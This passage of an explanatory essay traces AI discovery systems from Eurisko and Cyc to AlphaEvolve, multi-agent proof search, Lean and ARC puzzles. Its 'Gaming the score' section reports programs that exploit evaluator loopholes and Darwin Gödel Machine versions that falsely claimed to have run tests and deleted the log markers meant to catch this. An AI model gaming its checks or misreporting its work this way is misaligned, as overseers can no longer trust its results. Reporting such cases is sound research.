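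These programs are heuristics, so AlphaEvolve does one of the things Lenat wanted Eurisko to do, which was to produce new heuristics. The programs that do best early in a run tend to search widely, and later ones make fine adjustments. Eurisko needed a lot of computing time to test its heuristics. AlphaEvolve avoids most of this problem because every heuristic has the same narrow purpose and receives a numerical score. One slow call to the language model can lead to millions of quick trials.

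AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. One improvement concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The smaller the set, the better. In a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of size

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

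For p = 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. Mathematicians already had the first two terms, so only the later terms were an improvement. Another Google system, Deep Think, then proved the formula correct.

Georgiev and his co-authors concluded that AlphaEvolve was excellent at producing results "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find, but was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

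### What the experts supplied

Setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours. Someone had to choose the problem, write the evaluator and advise the model in the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues say that specialists in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. They base this on experience rather than measurement, but they also describe an experiment that isolates the effect of a hint.

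The experiment was about Nikodym sets. A set of points in a q by q grid is a Nikodym set if every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is again to make the set small, which means leaving out as many points as possible. Without help, AlphaEvolve left out a number of points that grew only like q log q. The researchers then ran it again and mentioned that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, without saying how. For q = 961, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 29,800 points instead of 6,600. AlphaEvolve immediately began finding better sets and eventually reached the size they had named.

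People also helped by changing the score. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Counting the pairs that touch gives no credit for near misses, so people used a score based on the distances between cylinders, which rises as they get closer. This led to a solution faster. Sometimes the experts took over from the program. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed surfaces so complicated that Deep Think had difficulty analysing them. The mathematicians simplified the idea by hand and found a better construction than the program's.

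This is steering, though most of it happens before a run instead of every morning, and it can take much longer than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes specialists who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only by seeing what AlphaEvolve produced.

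### How these searches stall

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, of four programs similar to AlphaEvolve. The typical run was "jackpot-then-flat", meaning a large gain followed by little improvement. Half the runs on programming contests had found their best program by about the midpoint, and half of those on mathematics by about three-quarters of the way through. The best program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the other attempts had not contributed to it.

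In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, often just five rounds before. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

Some late progress also came from adjusting numbers rather than from invention. The researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust the numbers in them, with 24 trials each. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the best score of the entire run. In one case, the run had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. Older software did this job better than the language model. A hundred rounds is short, though, and AlphaEvolve's runs go on for thousands of samples.

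Variety can be lost even without scoring, which removes odd programs before they can develop. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky had a model change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In 87 per cent of these chains, more than 93 per cent of the changes led back to a structure the model had already produced, with only details such as "left" and "right" swapped. Random changes led back to earlier structures less often.

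This result fits poorly with Lenat's last explanation of exhaustion. The model uses far more knowledge than random mutation does, and that knowledge seems to pull it towards programs of a familiar shape, a kind of preconception that Eurisko lacked. But the experiment used a toy language with 17 instructions and mostly one small, cheap model. A real search also has an evaluator to push the model out of such loops.

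*Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) offers a reason why showing a model its own best work can backfire. Let A be the best possible algorithm and E the earlier programs and scores in the prompt. By Bayes' rule,

P(A given the task and E) / P(A given the task) = P(E given the task and A) / P(E given the task)

If all the earlier programs start by sorting the data and the best algorithm does no sorting, such examples are less likely to appear with the best algorithm than in general, so the right-hand side is below 1. If it is one half, showing the model these examples cuts its chance of finding the best algorithm from, say, 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The next program will probably sort too and become another misleading example. With a small model, two published search programs did worse than asking the model from scratch each time.

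### Getting a search moving again

The oldest remedy is to keep several populations apart. FunSearch divides its programs among "islands" that develop separately. It periodically deletes all the programs on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each of those islands with a copy of a good program from a surviving one. This discards a lot of work, but on the branches least likely to produce better programs.

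*RankEvolve* (2026), a search for better ways of ranking documents, adds a grid to each island. The grid sorts programs by their length and by how much they differ from the rest. A new program has to beat only the one in its own square, so a long, unusual program can survive even if a short, conventional one scores higher. *RankEvolve* does this because, according to the paper, always changing the current best program would soon stall the search.

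Mixing models can also add variety. Georgiev and colleagues found that a run with only the most expensive models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used a cheap model too. The cheap model's ideas were worse on average but different. It still could not replace the better model on hard problems such as Nikodym sets, where it never reached the most elaborate constructions. This suggests that a more capable model takes longer to run out of new ideas.

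*Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* proposes the more radical step of training the language model during the search, using the programs that have done well. This would revive Eurisko's idea of a program that improves its own way of making changes, but it would do so by adjusting weights instead of rewriting rules.

All these methods rearrange or reuse what the search already has. Expert hints and new evaluators add something from outside. The Nikodym experiment suggests that a single sentence can make a large difference. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of help on the same stalled runs.

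### Gaming the score

AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluator, so it cannot award itself points as H59 did, but it can still exploit a badly written evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which programs found loopholes instead of solutions. For example, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check it only at a limited number of points. A program can then score well with a function that dips below zero between those points.

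A closer parallel to H59 is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. This coding agent edits its own code and keeps the versions that do well on programming tests. Some versions reported running tests that they had never run. The researchers tried to select against this by scoring versions on how rarely it happened, using markers in the agent's log to detect it. One version got a good score by removing the markers, although its instructions prohibited this. Like H59, it changed the records used to judge it and left the work undone. Lenat's remedy, a layer of code that the program cannot change, would apply here too.

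### Choosing experiments

Much of Eurisko's work was deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests modern models on this skill alone, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same for everyone, wrote the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

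The measure was computing time. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, equivalent to doing the expert's 40 hours of experiments in about 17. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person.

Newer models also kept improving their solutions for longer. After 30 hours, 43 per cent of attempts by Claude Fable 5.1 were still improving, compared with 21 per cent of attempts by GPT-5. Older models often kept their first working solution and spent the remaining time adjusting its settings, much as in the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded.

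Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the submitted solutions against the published literature. Most followed a standard recipe or combined known methods, and some modified a known method. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' solutions. Forty hours on a well-defined problem may be a poor setting for invention by either people or models.

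The problems also came with a clear score, which research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of one strong model fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. Nor did they test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. On that, the results are weaker:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent and another researcher about 77 per cent.
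- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what people published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Matching other people's choices is an imperfect test, since a good new idea may be one that nobody else had. The research group Epoch AI instead tested six recent models against the quality it expects of its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious weakness in a program that had to judge its own discoveries.

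But the models are improving quickly. In the October round of the test in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models averaged 65 per cent of the available marks. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 got 82 per cent.

### Ten thousand agents

Lenat estimated that a program makes about as many discoveries as it has heuristics, then stops. The strongest challenge to that view came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased language model produced the proof, working together for 88 hours.

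If all of them had run the whole time, that would be 880,000 hours of work, or a century. They sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

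The agents wrote mathematical arguments, and unlike in FunSearch, no evaluator gave them a running score. But they built on their own output, which Haase had considered essential for avoiding exhaustion. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Their solution became the starting point for the harder problem.

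Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the agents as working largely autonomously. That is fair for the mathematics, but OpenAI lists a good deal of steering. Its staff:

- gave different versions of the problem to separate groups and encouraged them to try different approaches
- decided, after the Euler result, that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, and moved agents to it from other problems
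- gave those agents the Euler solution
- replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through
- used another AI tool to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the others.

The group that found the proof had received such insights. FunSearch also keeps its islands apart and then lets ideas pass between them, but in this case people decided when to do so.

After this result, it is hard to argue that a machine's search must soon stop producing good ideas. AM's ideas were getting worse within a few hours, only a few steps from its starting point, whereas these agents were still productive after three and a half days on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years. Nobody ran the same search without the interventions, so it is unknown whether the agents could have solved the problem unattended. It is also unknown how long they could have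 continued, since the effort ended with the solution. OpenAI announced no solution to the other prize problems it tried, but it had taken agents off them, so the lack of solutions doesn't show that those searches stalled.

Credit for the result is in dispute. OpenAI started its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. It later connected the rumour with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The pair had in fact solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledges that they did so first. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before the pair released it. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's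 use of its products helped improve its models.

The rumour matters to the question of steering, whatever the truth about the data. Telling AlphaEvolve that a better Nikodym set existed had been enough to change what it found. At OpenAI, the rumour persuaded the staff that these problems were worth thousands of agents. The agents could not learn from it which answer was right, because OpenAI gave some groups versions of the problem that called for a proof and others versions that called for a disproof.

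## Combining written logic with trained networks, 2023–2026

In his last year, Lenat worked with Gary Marcus on a long account of what he had learned from Cyc, including the reasons for its failures. The draft had grown to nearly 40,000 words when Lenat fell ill, and Marcus recalls in his obituary of Lenat that they never finished it. Lenat instead wrote a shorter article on what language models might learn from Cyc. Marcus helped polish it, and it came out on 31 July 2023.

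In the article, Lenat and Marcus list sixteen abilities that a general AI would need before people could trust it when mistakes have serious consequences.

| Ability | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Give its reasons, with the source of each fact |
| Deduction | Draw the conclusions people would draw, and notice contradictions |
| Induction | Generalize from cases, and estimate how long a fact will stay true |
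| Analogy | Compare things from distant subjects |
| Abduction | Find the best explanation for what it observes |
| Theory of mind | Keep a model of what each listener knows, and of its own limits |
| Quantifier fluency | Handle "every" and "some" |
| Modal fluency | Handle hopes, fears and beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs |
| Defeasibility | Revise its conclusions when new information arrives |
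| Pro and con arguments | Weigh the reasons for several possible answers |
| Contexts | Keep track of when, where and for whom a statement holds |
| Meta-reasoning | Judge its own knowledge, and change tactics when stuck |
| Explicit ethics | Follow principles that everyone affected can inspect |
| Speed | Answer fast enough for the task |
| Language and body | Converse, see and move as well as the task requires |
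| Knowledge | Have the background that people take for granted, and look up the rest |

Some of these demands go beyond what people usually do. Lenat and Marcus think that when a program in a critical job revises a conclusion, it might have to track down everyone it misinformed, which few people do when they change their minds.

The list has no tests or pass marks, so nobody can use it to rank two systems objectively. It also favours Cyc, whose builders had spent decades on contexts, defaults and competing arguments. But it includes speed and language, two areas where Cyc was weak and language models were strong.

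### Five ways to join Cyc and a language model

Lenat and Marcus propose five ways for the two kinds of program to work together:

1. Cyc checks what the model writes and rejects false statements.
2. Cyc generates millions or billions of true statements for training future models.
3. The model translates English into CycL, and Cyc repairs the result.
4. Cyc works out what follows from a conversation and passes the new conclusions to the model.
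5. Cyc looks for reasons that would explain an answer found by statistics.

Cycorp had already tried something like the last of these with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had a database of patients' genomes and diseases, but the correlations between mutations and diseases were extremely noisy. Cyc searched for a chain of causes behind each correlation. In one example, a mutation affected a nearby gene, the gene's protein sped up a reaction, and about ten steps later the patient's bones weakened early. The chain also implied slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could look for in the database. This is a good use of explicit reasoning because the data can contradict an explanation at several points. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many explanations passed.

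The other proposals were plans. In 2025, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues still described the combination of Cyc and a language model as "purely an idea for the future" in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*. Other researchers have tried similar ideas with other logical programs.

Geometry provided a test of the idea about training data. In January 2024 Trieu Trinh and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described AlphaGeometry, which joins a language model to a logical engine. The engine derived whatever followed from random diagrams, producing about 100 million theorems with proofs. The model trained only on these and learned to suggest extra points and lines for a diagram, while the engine did the rest of the reasoning. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier program solved 10. Everything the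 engine derived was true, because geometry has exact rules. Most of Cyc's assertions, however, are true only by default, so a billion conclusions drawn from them would include many false ones.

In an early test, the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question into CycL. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result amazed the team until they saw that it had the date touching the object, left out the person, and gave several relations the wrong names or the wrong number of arguments. Lenat and Marcus thought it might still be easier for Cyc to repair such output than to start from English alone. Cyc could already turn its assertions into passable English, so they also suggested training the model to translate that English back into CycL, with the original assertions as the answer key.

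Amazon sells a service that checks a model's answers against written rules. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes how such systems work. A language model translates documents into logic, people review the translation, and a reasoning program tests later answers against it. For example, if a staff handbook allows parental leave only after a year's service, the program can reject an answer saying that leave is available after six months. Chaudhri and colleagues say these systems have shown promise but give no error rates. Mistranslation is a serious risk because the program would then consistently enforce the wrong rule.

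### Sixteen requirements plus two

Tudor and colleagues think the logical half of such a system can be much simpler than Cyc. They use s(CASP), an open-source reasoning program with a small number of general mechanisms in place of Cyc's 1,100 specialized modules. Two of its rules might read:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X)    :- penguin(X).
```

The first rule means that X flies if X is a bird and nothing shows that X is abnormal. The second makes penguins abnormal. The program works backward from a question, as MYCIN did, and its record of the steps serves as the explanation. People don't have to write every rule by hand, because a companion program called FOLD can learn the rule about birds from examples, then add the exception when the examples include a penguin that doesn't fly.

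Tudor and colleagues add two requirements to the original sixteen. The first is to detect inconsistencies, such as a person sitting and standing at the same time. A program with this constraint can work out that someone in a chair must get up before turning on a light across the room. The second is to reason about several possible worlds, so that a program can accept a talking fish in a cartoon but not in real life.

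Their group has also built chatbots that put a language model in front of s(CASP). One recommends restaurants:

1. The language model turns the customer's words into logical facts.
2. s(CASP) compares these with what it needs, such as the customer's budget and favourite food, and has the model ask for anything missing.
3. s(CASP) chooses a restaurant by its rules.
4. The language model puts the choice and the reasons into English.

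The language model can misinterpret the customer's request, but it does not choose the restaurant. This design is close to what Lenat and Marcus wanted, though it covers only one small subject.

The group then scored three approaches on all eighteen requirements. The table counts its verdicts.

| Approach | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Deep learning | 4 | 5 | 9 |
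| s(CASP) | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Tudor and colleagues were grading their own system, and some of these scores are hard to defend. They give s(CASP) full marks for breadth of knowledge and Cyc none, yet conclude that s(CASP) still needs "a large foundation of commonsense knowledge like Cyc already possesses". They also fail Cyc on quantifier fluency, which they redefine as coping with missing information. Lenat and Marcus used the term to mean handling "every" and "some", which CycL does well.

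Better evidence for s(CASP) comes from Finland, where the company Forsante uses it in a guide for the drug clozapine. The guide has European certification as a medical device. Explicit rules succeeded here, but in the kind of narrow specialty where expert systems had always done well.

### Plans for a public successor

More than 50 researchers met at a workshop at AAAI 2025, a large AI conference, to discuss the kind of knowledge base that s(CASP) lacks. Chaudhri and colleagues wrote up the resulting plan for a public knowledge base that people can examine and verify, released under a permissive licence and maintained by a non-profit foundation. They say Cyc saw limited use partly because it was private.

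Their proposal is modeled on Hugging Face, a website where people share trained neural networks. An engineer building a household robot could download a module about kitchens with one command, as programmers already do with code. Each statement in a module would come with its source and the context in which it holds. Language models would draft much of the material, and people would check it. The group also wants tests that examine the reasoning steps as well as the answer, and suggests using Cyc to help generate these tests.

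Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer. A worldwide community would be even harder to coordinate, which is one reason to doubt the plan. Chaudhri and colleagues would avoid some of these problems by allowing many separate modules, written in different logical languages. But they also want the modules to work together, for instance by linking environmental knowledge to health, and they admit there is no easy way to translate between the languages. Cyc largely avoided this problem by having everyone write in CycL.

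In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked common sense. Chaudhri and colleagues consider the question still open, but they acknowledge that neural networks and simpler databases now do many of the jobs he planned for Cyc, including translation and speech recognition.

### Lean and the checking of proofs

Written logic and trained networks already work well together in mathematics. The logical part is usually Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

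```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n a b : Nat)
    (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c :=
  ⟨a + b, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if m is twice a and n is twice b, then m + n is twice some number c. The last line proves it by taking c to be a + b, substituting 2a and 2b for m and n, and using the rule that 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b.

A language model can write that last line. The kernel, a fixed program of a few thousand lines, then checks that every step follows from the rules of the logic, so even a model that is wrong 999 times in a thousand can't get a false theorem accepted. If the model had given a × b as the number, Lean would have rejected the proof, and the model could have tried again using the error message.

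Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also learned from this checking. A language model translated about a million mathematical problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on them, adjusting its weights when Lean accepted a proof. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, because AlphaProof could still train on a wrongly translated problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. But people had translated the problems by hand, and some took up to three days to solve.

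Translation into formal language has improved greatly since GPT-3's attempt at CycL. In September 2025, Math, Inc. announced that its program Gauss had turned a proof of the strong prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, into about 25,000 lines of Lean in three weeks. Mathematicians had supplied an outline and guidance. Computers have since checked far more important new proofs, including OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

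Lean succeeds partly because it does less than Cyc was meant to do. Both use highly expressive languages, with the same limits on automatic proof. But a neural network can search for a proof so that Lean only has to check it, which is much easier than finding one. Cyc's engine had to find its own arguments among tens of millions of assertions.

Long arguments are also more reliable in Lean than in Cyc, where most steps are only usually true. In a proof that Lean accepts, every step follows from the ones before, so a longer proof is no less reliable than a short one.

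The larger difference is where the knowledge comes from. Lean starts with a few general axioms and rules. People had built a library of more than 200,000 theorems on top of them by 2025, and some of that work is data entry much like Cyc's. But Lean checks every proof, so a careless contributor cannot add a false theorem. Cyc's staff could not have checked in a comparable way that a melted statue is no longer a statue. No set of mathematical axioms implies that parents smile when their children learn to walk, so someone has to supply such facts, or a program has to learn them.

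Lean also can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. By convention, dividing by zero in Lean gives zero, so a carelessly written statement may be true for a reason that has nothing to do with the real problem. People still have to read the definitions and the statement, though not every line of the proof.

Physicists are building a similar library, PhysLean, but Chaudhri and colleagues warn that Lean is hard for people without training in formal logic to use.

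### AlexNot

Proof checkers still need a separate source of ideas. AlexNot was built to see how far a program can get at supplying them without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change that follows a hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help.

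AlexNot searches for a short program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. The total to make as small as possible is roughly

length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

Listing the colours of a 10 by 10 grid takes 100 entries, while "flip it left to right" is one short instruction. If that instruction gets 98 cells right, the instruction plus two corrections is still much shorter than the full list. AlexNot keeps many candidate programs, alters them, and uses hand-written heuristics to suggest promising changes. The heuristics draw on ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and sameness. Lenat had chosen AM's starting concepts on a similar basis.

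AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles, equivalent to 16 out of 120. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of the final contest, released on 4 December. The table lists them with AlexNot's results and a score for one of Google's models, taken from a list compiled by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

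| System | Type | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic | Public | 13.33% |
| NVARC, 2025 | Neural | Private | 24.03% |
| AlexNot with NVARC, 2026 | Combined | Contest leaderboard | 31.53% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Language model | Not stated | 84.6% |
| Fields Model, December 2026 | Not stated | Private | 91.25% |

Case and Danger describe AlexNot as on a par with the top three contest entries of 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, reports that the third entry scored 12.6 per cent. But that score was on hidden puzzles, whereas anyone designing heuristics can look at the public ones. This is partly why the organisers recognize records only on hidden puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

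The combined score of 31.53 per cent suggests that AlexNot and NVARC often solve different puzzles. If they succeeded on puzzles independently of each other, at least one of them would solve about 34 per cent (1 − 0.867 × 0.760), which is not far above the actual score. This calculation is only rough, because the three scores probably come from different puzzle sets.

However, AlexNot scores far below the best systems. Even a small neural network of 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the 2026 leaderboard. The winning system may not be purely neural, because Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning as well as to systems that adapt during the test. Case and Danger offer AlexNot as proof that explicit reasoning can solve some unfamiliar puzzles with little computing power, in steps that a person can read, but they don't recommend a return to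 purely symbolic AI.

### Where symbols belong

Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit world models, meaning representations of things and their relations that a program can update and reason from. He calls Cyc an experiment that "never fully gelled", but thinks Lenat was working on the right problem. In September 2026 Marcus saw support for his view in a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent under standard conditions. While playing, the model wrote itself compact notes on the state of the game and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product built and used symbolic models. He added that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and he expected problems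 with open-ended real-world tasks.

The same notes support the view that trained networks will take over the work of symbolic programs. Nobody at OpenAI had to type in a description of the games, and a network produced the symbols as needed. Geoffrey Hinton said bluntly in a 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything", though he thought it would take several more breakthroughs. Sutton's essay on the bitter lesson makes a related case against building in human knowledge. The mathematical olympiads are good evidence for this view. A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, a Google DeepMind language model did better within the contest's time limit, writing its proofs in English without Lean.

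That result weakens the claim that a network needs a separate logical program to reason well. The reasoning still needs to be checked, since people had to mark the English proofs.

Others would keep most knowledge in the weights and use written logic only as a tool and a check. Christian Szegedy, who later founded Math, Inc., proposed in 2020 that networks should learn to translate mathematics into formal language while a proof checker corrects them. Language models now routinely write and run short programs for arithmetic instead of generating the answer directly. In the 2026 ARC contest, the winning paper, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gave a model a full record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code. This approach needs no hand-written common sense, but it works best where a program can look up, calculate or check the answer.

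Many researchers wanted a larger role for symbols. In a 2025 survey of the AI community, which Chaudhri and colleagues cite, 61.8 per cent of respondents thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned at a human level. The survey came before that year's olympiad, so opinions may have changed since.
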